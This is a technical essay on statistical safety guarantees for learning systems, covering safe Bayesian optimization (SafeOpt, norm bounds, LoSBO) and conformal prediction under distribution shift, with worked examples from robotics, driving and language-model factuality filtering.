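With a constraint, if the permanent term is larger than the known safe policy's safety margin, the agent can never become confident enough to try anything else. It will run the safe policy forever, which keeps people safe but makes the learning pointless. A system can avoid both failures when its model error is small compared with the safety margin. To show this, a safety case needs a bound on the worst error over all states and actions. That bound has to come from knowledge of the system, because test data can refute it but not establish it.

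## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and the unknown norm bound

Methods based on Gaussian processes also need a bound on an unknown quantity, but hardly anyone can supply this one. These methods are useful for tuning a machine that is already running. A drone's controller, for example, has a few adjustable parameters. Nobody knows in advance how well the drone will fly at a given setting, each trial takes time, and some settings crash the drone. Bayesian optimization tries to find a good setting in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the next setting. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires performance to stay at or above a threshold h in every trial.

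The best-known algorithm for safe exploration with Gaussian processes is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers have since used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, with probability at least 1 − δ. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines those assumptions and measures how often SafeOpt fails when one of them is false.

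### How SafeOpt works

Let f(x) be the machine's performance at setting x. Gaussian process regression starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses how closely performance at x should resemble performance at x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two settings and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the resemblance fades. From the noisy measurements so far, the method computes two numbers for every setting:

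μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here y is the vector of measurements, K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings already tried, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and those settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the user assumes. The mean μ(x) is the estimate of f(x). The standard deviation σ(x) measures the remaining uncertainty, which is small near settings already tried and larger far from them.

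In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It computes the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) and intersects it with the bands from earlier rounds. This gives a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x).
2. It expands the safe set, which starts with a few settings that the user knows to be safe. By the same rule as in the previous section, a new setting x′ joins if l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set, where L is a Lipschitz constant for f.
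3. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best one and those whose measurement might let the set grow.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, and adds the result to the data.

Suppose h is 0 and L is 2, and at some setting μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.1. With β = 2, the lower limit is 0.6, so SafeOpt certifies every setting within a distance of 0.3. With β = 5, the lower limit is 0.3 and the distance shrinks to 0.15. With β = 10, the lower limit is −0.2, and SafeOpt certifies nothing new from this measurement.

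Safety therefore depends on β being large enough for the band to contain f at every setting and in every round. Most analyses use a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017:

β_t = B + R·√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

The measurement noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain, γ_{t−1}, is the most information that t − 1 measurements could give about f, and it depends on the kernel. δ is the violation probability, and B is an upper bound on the norm of f.

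B usually matters far more than δ. Suppose B is 10, R is 0.1 and the kernel equals 1 at zero distance. Under the theorem's conditions, γ is at most about 7 after 20 trials, so with δ = 1%, β is at most about 10.5. Lowering δ to one in a million raises that bound to only about 10.7. A developer can therefore quote a very small δ with almost no loss of performance, but whether the claim is true depends on B.

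The measurements y also don't appear in the formulas for σ and β. With a fixed kernel and a fixed B, the width of the band therefore depends on where the trials took place but not on their results. The band is just as narrow when the results are inconsistent with the model as when they fit it.

### What the norm measures

Every kernel has an associated space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains all weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps, along with certain limits of such sums. For f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is given by

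‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, but abrupt changes add much more. If f is +1 at one setting and −1 at another, its norm must be at least √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two settings. For settings far apart, k is close to 0 and this minimum is about 1.4. For settings only a fifth of a length scale apart, k is 0.98 and the minimum is about 10. The norm depends on both how large the function gets and how abruptly it changes relative to the kernel's length scale. If the user changes the length scale, the same function has a different norm.

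The guarantee assumes that f lies in the kernel's space and that the user knows a valid bound B on its norm. Together these assumptions amount to realizability, with the functions of norm at most B as the hypothesis class. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) call the first assumption harmless in most cases and the second a severe limitation.

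Assuming that f belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space is not entirely harmless. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, defend the assumption by pointing out that, with many kernels, some function in the space comes as close to f as one likes. But if f itself is outside the space, the norms of these approximations grow without limit as they approach f, so no finite norm bound B is valid.

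A wrong length scale is enough to cause safety violations. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, ran SafeOpt with a squared exponential kernel whose length scale was three times too long. A function built from the correct kernel's narrower bumps isn't in the smoother kernel's function space. More than 10% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe, even when B equalled the function's true norm under the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also found violations with a different kernel and a length scale four times too long. They report a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and these figures can't both be right because the overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate. Their experiment therefore shows that a wrong length scale can cause violations, but it doesn't reliably establish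 how often.

### What happens when β is too small

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the common default of 2 on 100 random functions of one variable. Each function had a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel, and SafeOpt used that same kernel. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, which made a substantial part of the range unsafe. They set L 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with fresh noise and 20 trials in each run.

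They then repeated the test with a valid formula for β, which replaces γ with a quantity computed from the settings already tried. They used δ = 0.01 and several values of B. The last row of the table is for LoSBO, their proposed alternative. Final performance is how far the model's top-rated setting gets from the threshold towards the true maximum.

| Algorithm | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
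|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2. When β was set by the valid formula with the true norm of 10, no runs were unsafe. When the same formula used an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the chosen δ corresponded to at most 100.

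The row for B = 2.5 should worry a reviewer more than the row for β = 2. The theorem's 1% limit on unsafe runs applies to each function separately, and a user has only one machine, which may be like the worst function in the set. Averaged over all 100 functions, however, 0.859% of runs were unsafe, so a team that tested its software on a collection of functions and reported the average would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee held.

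A separate check of the band also found large differences between functions. With β = 2 and 100 random measurements, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. Because the rate must lie between 0 and 100%, a spread that wide means the band nearly always held for many functions and nearly always failed for some.

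The failure rates come from synthetic functions with a threshold near the middle of their range, and they don't carry over to real machines. SafeOpt with a constant β has worked well on real robots. But Fiedler and colleagues point out that tuning β means lowering it until something goes wrong, and SafeOpt exists for cases where nothing may go wrong even once. This objection seems decisive for a safety case, because the theorem doesn't cover a β found by trial and error, even though that β may work well on the next similar machine.

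### Why nobody can supply the norm

Estimating the norm from measurements alone gives only a lower bound. Many functions pass through any finite set of points, and without noise the fitted mean is the one with the smallest norm. The true function may have a narrow dip between two measurements, which would increase its norm without affecting the data. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, plotted the norm of the fitted mean as data accumulated and saw it approach the true norm from below.

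Safe exploration makes the norm bound harder to estimate because the algorithm collects data only where it has certified safety, while performance may change most abruptly where the system becomes unstable. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state is multiplied by a parameter a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Data from the stable side give little indication of how steep the performance function becomes just past the boundary.

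Mathematicians have many other ways to express the norm. For some kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. Much of learning theory requires only that the norm be finite, but SafeOpt can't run without a number as input.

Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either. As B grows, β grows and the lower limits fall, until no setting passes the check. In the table, setting B to twice the true norm left 68% of runs unable to start. When Tokmak and colleagues assumed five times the true norm in a small example, the algorithm found nothing it could safely sample. A user who doesn't know the norm also can't tell whether a given B is large enough to be safe. If the algorithm doesn't explore, it is tempting to lower B until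 it does, as with the Lipschitz constant in the previous section.

### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Fiedler's group responded by taking the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, still uses the Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next. But after a measurement y at setting x, it certifies a new setting x′ only if

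y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is a limit on the size of the measurement noise.

The proof is an induction like the one in the previous section, with a noisy measurement in place of the lower confidence limit. The noise can have raised the reading by at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E. Between x and x′, f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′). Therefore

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

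and x′ is safe too. The kernel, the norm and β don't appear in the argument. A bad kernel can make the search slow, but it can't make it unsafe, and users can tune β as they like. The theorem allows no violations at all, so δ is 0.

Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown as well, and that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating a norm. As a defence of the original SafeOpt this is weak, because that algorithm needs L in addition to B. LoSBO gives up the norm bound and the membership assumption in exchange for a hard limit on noise. (The objection has more force for later variants of SafeOpt that do without L.)

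Still, L is a real assumption, and the experiments don't test it. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%, so the zero violations in LoSBO's row are what the theorem predicts. They didn't report what happens when L is too low. They can't estimate L from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe.

The advantage of the slope limit L is that an expert can judge whether a proposed value is too low. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. This works less well close to an instability. In the example with the parameter a, the final size of the disturbance changes by 22,000 over a parameter difference of 0.0002, an average slope of about 110 million. With an L that large, LoSBO would hardly move beyond the points it had already tested. L is therefore easiest to justify for machines whose performance degrades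 gradually.

The noise limit E is often easier to determine, since many sensors have a specified maximum error. But normally distributed noise has no maximum. If E is four standard deviations, about one reading in 30,000 is too high by more than E, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic again. E also affects false alarms. At a setting that is only just safe, noise can push the reading below h and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid this, and did so in their experiments. LoSBO has no proof that it explores well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck in some cases, although they didn't come across any.

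### Estimating the norm with simulated functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to estimate an upper bound on it. The data alone provide only a lower bound, so the group simulates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise but otherwise vary freely. They know the norm of each function, and they require B to be at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. In an example with a true norm of 1, this minimum fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

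This B is valid with high probability if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The paper acknowledges that some functions violate this condition, particularly when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the simulator draws its coefficients from too narrow a range. It also doesn't prove that the resulting algorithm is safe.

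The 2025 follow-up sorts the norms of 1,000 simulated functions, discards some of the largest and takes the largest that remains as the norm bound B. With the settings that Tokmak and colleagues used, it can discard nearly 80. Under the theorem, with 99% confidence, the probability that the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This allows a violation in about 11% of runs, compared with 1% for SafeOpt with a known norm and the same δ. A stronger guarantee requires a larger B, which slows exploration.

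The proof keeps the smallest estimate of B so far and concludes that the probability of a valid bound is the same for all rounds together as for one. This step is worth checking, because the smallest of several bounds is generally more likely to be too low than any one of them.

The main difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is the assumption that the true function's norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The true function is fixed, nobody can sample from the distribution it is assumed to come from, and the simulator in effect supplies a prior. The method therefore still relies on a realizability assumption, but the assumption is now about the program that generates random functions instead of the norm bound B.

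Their test of the estimate shares this limitation. They generated 200 functions and underestimated the norm of only two, far fewer than the theorem allows. But the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, like the ones in the simulator, so the result is strong evidence that the calculation works but little evidence that a real machine resembles the simulator. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 30 iterations without a failure. Even if the iterations had been independent, a failure rate of up to 9.5% per iteration would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence.

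In simulated robot tasks, the method was safer than SafeOpt with a norm bound guessed too low and explored better than SafeOpt with one guessed too high. Anyone already planning to use SafeOpt should probably prefer this method to guessing. For a safety case, though, it's hard to see why an expert would vouch for the simulator more readily than for B. The most important hazard may be a single narrow region where the machine fails, and a simulator that scatters bumps at random isn't especially likely to produce it.

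### Accepting some violations

A safety guarantee can do without any assumption about the function if it allows some violations. The method of Zhang and colleagues ensures that at most a fraction α of the T trials are unsafe, whatever the function. It borrows from online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of its prediction sets based on past errors.

The algorithm keeps a tally that rises by η(1 − a) after each unsafe trial and falls by ηa after each safe one. The user chooses the step size η, and the algorithm computes the target rate a, which is somewhat below α, from T, α, η and the starting tally. The tally determines β. When the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm uses only the settings that the user knew to be safe from the start. This brings the tally back down, so it stays bounded, which limits the number of violations.

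Suppose that T is 20, α is 10%, η is 2 and the tally starts at 0. Then a is about 2.6%. If the first trial is unsafe, the tally jumps to 1.95 and then falls by only 0.05 per safe trial, so the algorithm uses all 19 remaining trials on the starting settings. The run ends with one of the two permitted violations and yields almost no new information. If every trial is safe, the tally stays at or below zero and β is 0, so the band has no width and the algorithm accepts any setting whose estimated performance is acceptable. A good safety record therefore makes the algorithm less cautious, because it is designed to allow unsafe trials up to the rate α.

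The theorem is stated for any α above zero, but its proof requires a to be nonnegative, which means the budget αT must be more than one violation. A limit of 1% over 50 trials allows half a violation, which in practice means none. No method of this type can guarantee that, because these methods identify unsafe settings by trying them.

The remaining assumptions are much easier to justify than a norm bound. The user must have a safe setting to start from and must learn after every trial whether it was safe. If that feedback is noisy, the user also needs a bound on how often the noise is large, and the guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ. The designer of a trial can arrange most of this. However, the method can't distinguish a minor violation from a disaster. One of Zhang's test cases is film recommendation, where a trial counts as unsafe if the viewer gives the film fewer than four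 stars out of five. A few low ratings do no harm, but the same theorem applied to a drone permits a few crashes.

Sometimes the algorithm doesn't even get feedback on whether a choice was safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) considers trials in which "safe" means not much worse than the standard treatment. A patient who receives a new blood-pressure drug doesn't also receive the standard one, so nobody observes how that patient would have done on it. The method estimates an upper limit for the missing outcome from earlier patients and lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in that estimate. If the overall limit is 5% and the estimate has a 1% chance of error, the algorithm has to aim for a violation rate of about 4%. With four such estimates, it has to aim for about 1%.

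This reintroduces an assumption about the world, that the earlier patients are exchangeable with the new ones or become so after correct reweighting, for instance when the new hospital serves an older population. Avery and colleagues found that the shortfall in coverage grows as the weights become less accurate. They also warn that controlling the violation rate alone isn't enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.

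## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

Conformal prediction produces prediction sets that contain the correct answer with a guaranteed frequency. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which Avery and colleagues also need between earlier and later patients. Robot planners use these sets to avoid places where a pedestrian may go, and developers of language models use them to decide which answers or statements to keep. The guarantee needs no hypothesis class, norm bound or Lipschitz constant, so it may seem to avoid the problems in the previous two sections.

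### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished predictor and some calibration examples that played no part in training it. Suppose the predictor forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The user chooses a score that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the distance between the forecast and the actual position. With n calibration scores and an error target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

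k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a target of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 1.4 metres, the prediction set for every new pedestrian is a disc of radius 1.4 metres around the forecast. If k is larger than n, the set has to contain every possible answer. A useful set therefore takes at least 9 calibration scores for a 10% target, 99 for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target.

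The proof ranks the new pedestrian's score among the 99 calibration scores, assuming that no two scores are equal (ties can only raise the coverage). Exchangeability makes every ordering of the 100 scores equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, which means its rank is 90 or lower. This happens with probability 90/100.

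This argument doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. A predictor that always places the pedestrian at the town hall would also get 90% coverage, with a disc that might be a kilometre wide. A bad predictor makes the sets useless, but the guarantee still holds. The scores can also have any distribution, which is why the method is called "distribution-free".

Conformal prediction assumes that the data are exchangeable. Its proof needs all the ranks to be equally likely, and only exchangeability provides that. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from one population. Data from before and after a change in the world generally are not exchangeable.

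Violating exchangeability can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the forecast errors follow an exponential distribution and icy pavements double all of them. A disc that used to contain 90% of pedestrians now contains 68%. The threshold doesn't adjust, because it depends only on the old scores. Exchangeability can also fail before deployment. If the developer trains the predictor on the calibration examples, its errors on them will usually be smaller than on new pedestrians, and the disc will be too small.

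### Three meanings of 90% coverage

The rank argument gives coverage averaged over both the new example and the draw of the calibration set. This is the coverage a user would get by collecting 99 fresh calibration examples before every prediction. In practice, users calibrate once and keep the threshold for months, so they need to know the coverage of that particular threshold.

If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution (a stronger assumption than exchangeability), the coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a known distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the general formula. For 99 scores and a 90% coverage target, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a threshold with less than 90% coverage, and about 6% give less than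 85%. The user can't tell from the calibration scores whether their threshold falls short, but can choose a more cautious one. Using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. With 999 scores and the original method of setting the threshold for 90% coverage, the standard deviation falls to just under one point.

The difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for a particular system matters most when data are scarce. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tune a driver warning system so that at most a fraction ε of dangerous situations occur without an alert. The method calibrates only on dangerous situations and needs about 1/ε of them, so 30 are enough for a 5% limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed system misses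 fewer than 5% would take at least 59 dangerous situations, all of them caught. The method needs fewer because its guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 30 independent examples, the average miss rate is about 3%, but 21% of calibration sets produce a system that misses more than 5%, and a safety case for one finished system has to account for that 21%.

Luo and colleagues also point out that although each alert has a low probability of failing, the failures may be correlated. This matters little to a single driver, who will rarely need more than one alert. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because the guarantee would allow a 5% chance that all its cars fail to warn on the same day. In two driving datasets, they found little correlation between failures.

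A reviewer may also take "90% coverage" to mean a 90% chance of being right about a particular case, such as this pedestrian at this crossing. No method can guarantee that exactly without further assumptions, a result that *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites from earlier work. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains an example with exactly the same input. Without assumptions about how errors at similar inputs are related, the error at this input could be anything, and only a set containing practically every possible answer would be safe.

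Coverage can therefore be very uneven even when it averages 90%. Suppose 80% of driving is by day and 20% at night, and the sets contain the pedestrian 97% of the time by day and 62% at night. The average is 90%. Ye and colleagues measured gaps of this size with language models. Their sets contain several sampled answers, and coverage means that at least one is correct. On synthetic data with a 90% target, standard conformal prediction reached 90.2% overall but 57.4% in the worst of ten difficulty groups. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, it reached 95.1% overall but 79.9% in the worst of five groups. The mathematics sets contained 4.7 of the five sampled answers on average, so they ruled out few answers.

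Ye and colleagues let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as an estimate of its difficulty. This raised coverage in the worst group to 88.7% on the synthetic data and 88.5% on the mathematics problems. The method still assumes exchangeability, and its guarantee extends only to averages that the chosen features can express. Dangerous cases that differ in an omitted feature can still have low coverage. For AI agents, the number of steps already taken may be such a feature. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence of agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence late in the task that did not show up when they pooled all the steps.

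Uneven coverage also makes the average depend on how often each condition occurs. If the car in the example starts doing half its driving at night, its average coverage falls from 90% to 79.5%, although neither the pedestrians nor the predictor has changed.

### When calibration data come from elsewhere

Language models still make false statements when they answer from retrieved documents, and conformal filtering is one way to limit these errors. A program splits each answer into claims and scores how well the documents support each one. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold, calibrated so that, for example, 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim.

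In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) tested what happens when the calibration data don't match the test data. They filtered answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to requests for biographies, competition mathematics problems and search-engine questions. They set one filtering threshold using 50 questions of the same kind that the same model had answered, and another using 50 claims that GPT-4 had written and people had labelled. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant in mathematics. Small shortfalls would be weak evidence here, because coverage varies by about four percentage points between calibration sets of 50 scores even without a shift. Some scoring methods stayed above the target, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently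 with other models.

Chen and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the true test claims with plausible false ones. When the calibration data contained only 10% such claims, factuality was far below the target. Raising that share to 25% or more brought factuality back up, so the repair works if the developer knows roughly how common these errors will be. The repair also led to many more empty answers. An empty answer counts as factual, so a system can meet its factuality guarantee by returning nothing, and a safety case should report how often this happens.

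A shift can also occur when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su calibrated four open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with each model answering alone. The prediction sets contained the correct answer 90.0% of the time. When the models first saw peers agreeing on a wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%, averaged over three runs. Comparing the calibration and deployment questions would not have revealed this shift. Exchangeability has to hold for the scores, and so for everything that influences them, including the conversation around the question.

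### Controllers that change their own data

In both experiments, someone other than the calibrated system caused the mismatch, but in control the system itself can cause it. Engineers might record how pedestrians move around a car and use conformal prediction to find a safe radius around each forecast path. Once the planner uses this radius, the car drives differently and pedestrians respond differently, so their deviations from the forecast no longer follow the recorded distribution. Recalibrating changes the radius, which changes how the car drives and shifts the distribution again.

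In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car more strongly the closer it comes. Their forecast deliberately ignores this reaction. They wanted the pedestrian's whole path to stay within a given radius of the forecast in 90% of runs. With a radius of about 0.54, fixed at the start, the share of runs that did so (the coverage) fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated the radius after every round, coverage was also near zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. A radius of about 0.78 finally proved adequate. The early radius was probably too small because a distant car hardly disturbs the pedestrian, and a small radius then lets the car come close enough to cause large deviations.

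These figures measure coverage of the path, not collisions. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, every method, including those that ignored the shift, avoided all collisions. The researchers attribute this to how the other quadcopters were trained. They had learned to avoid collisions among vehicles that were also avoiding them, so changes in one vehicle's controller shifted their behaviour very little.

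Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. Only one vehicle used a conformal safety margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three used one in the three-vehicle test. The table shows how often a vehicle's true position was outside the predicted region and how often a run ended in a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: missed (target 15%) | Two vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: missed (target 10%) | Three vehicles: collisions |
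|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conformal margin | – | 43.0% | – | 35.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrated and retrained repeatedly | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. A reviewer therefore can't assume that this kind of shift will only make the calibration too cautious. The 40.4% figure understates the failure. The theorem guarantees that a vehicle's whole path stays inside the region in 90% of runs, but the table gives the miss rate for individual predictions, and the share of runs with at least one miss must be at least as high.

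Yet only 2.3% of those runs ended in a collision. Most misses do no harm, and the planner corrects its course at every step. All the conformal methods were much safer than driving without a margin. The evidence supports using such a margin as an engineering measure, but not quoting the theorem's 90%.

Repeated recalibration performs well in the table, but its guarantee applies only once the margin and the other vehicles' behaviour have stopped changing each other. Binny and Dixit prove that this happens if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how strongly the vehicles' paths respond to a change in the margin, and the other is how strongly the recalibrated margin responds to a change in the paths. With a product of 0.5, a one-metre change in the margin causes changes of at most 50 cm in the next round and 25 cm in the one after. With a product above 1, the changes can grow.

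They justify the first sensitivity for planners whose constraints vary smoothly. But a vehicle that must pass either left or right of an obstacle may switch sides after a tiny change in its margin. In the test with three vehicles, recalibration without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the researchers continued the process. The 11.0% in the table, slightly above the target, therefore depends on when they stopped.

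Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues try to keep every round safe, including those before the process settles. If q is the radius that the latest data call for, the next radius must be at least

q + β · (change in the controller's actions),

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move in response to a change in the car's actions. The new controller depends on the new radius, so the formula is circular. A second constant, which limits how much the controller changes with the radius, resolves this. Write κ for the product of the two constants and r for the current radius. When q is smaller than r, the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In the quadcopter study, r started at 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and q was about 1.31 metres, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. Without the allowance for the shift, it would have fallen directly to 1.31.

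This repair replaces exchangeability between rounds with known constants, and it also needs a starting radius that is already safe. A large enough radius may meet that requirement. The constant β is harder to find because it describes how strongly people react to a car. No finite β exists if a slight change in the car's speed can make a pedestrian decide to cross instead of wait. The paper also offers a way to estimate β from data, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

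Two details limit how far a safety case could rely on these experiments. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter study. Each round's guarantee also depends on a calibration set that has a 5% chance of being unrepresentative. Over 20 rounds, these probabilities can add up to 100%, leaving no guarantee that all the rounds are safe together.

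### Repairs for other shifts, and what they assume

When only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, reweighting the calibration scores can restore the guarantee. Each score is weighted by how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. For the car that now does half its driving at night instead of a fifth, daytime scores get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and night-time scores get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The threshold rises until the weighted coverage is back at 90%.

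Reweighting assumes that the user knows these ratios, that the calibration data include every kind of input the system will meet, and that the errors for a given input haven't changed. The last assumption fails in the experiment by Hu and Su. Each question is as common after the change as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

In 2023, Barber and colleagues proved a bound that needs neither exchangeability nor a particular kind of shift. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, restate it as

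coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ).

Z is the list of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same list with the new example and the i-th swapped. d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

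Suppose the examples are independent but their distribution shifts by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 from each example to the next. With 99 equally weighted examples and a target error rate of 10%, the bound guarantees 80.1% coverage. Weights that shrink by 5% with each step into the past raise this to 86.3%, but they make the threshold less stable because nearly two-thirds of the calibration weight falls on the latest 20 examples. Farinhas and colleagues extend the bound to other losses that shrink as the prediction set grows, such as the fraction of correct labels that the set leaves out.

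The bound is valuable because it shows that a small violation of exchangeability reduces coverage only slightly. It is hard to use in a safety case because, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge, the distances are usually unknown. They depend on the distribution of the next example, which no one has seen yet. A user can quantify the loss of coverage only by assuming a limit on the drift, and that assumption needs its own justification.

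Robust conformal prediction also needs such a limit, but uses it to enlarge the sets so that coverage stays at the target. The user specifies a radius r, and the guarantee holds for every test distribution within r of the calibration distribution. If r is a total variation distance, the worst case lowers coverage by exactly r. A user who wants 90% coverage despite a shift of 5% therefore has to calibrate for 95%. A shift of 10% would require calibrating for 100%, so the set would have to contain every possible answer. With a 1% error target, the method can avoid such all-inclusive sets only for shifts of less than 1%. Other distances are less restrictive. If the user knows that no score can grow by more than half a metre, adding half a metre to the threshold is enough.

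Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, say that nobody can know r without prior knowledge or data from the new conditions. To keep r small, they train a generative model to produce artificial calibration scores for the conditions the vehicle observes, such as traffic density. They then estimate how far these scores are from real ones. On a simulated two-lane road, the robust sets kept coverage at the 90% target across ten levels of shift. For conditions without any test data, the method pools data from the most similar known conditions. It therefore assumes that new conditions resemble recorded ones, which is least likely to be true in unprecedented situations. The safety theorem also assumes that the planner can always find a route that avoids the enlarged sets.

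### Long-run coverage and a single critical decision

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift at all. After every prediction, the system learns whether the set contained the correct answer and adjusts its working error level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The level can't drift far, because at 0 or below the set contains everything and at 1 or above it is empty. Adding up the updates shows that over T rounds the share of misses differs from α by at most (1 − α + γ)/(γT). This bound allows a miss rate of up to 19.1% over 1,000 rounds and up to 10.1% over 100,000.

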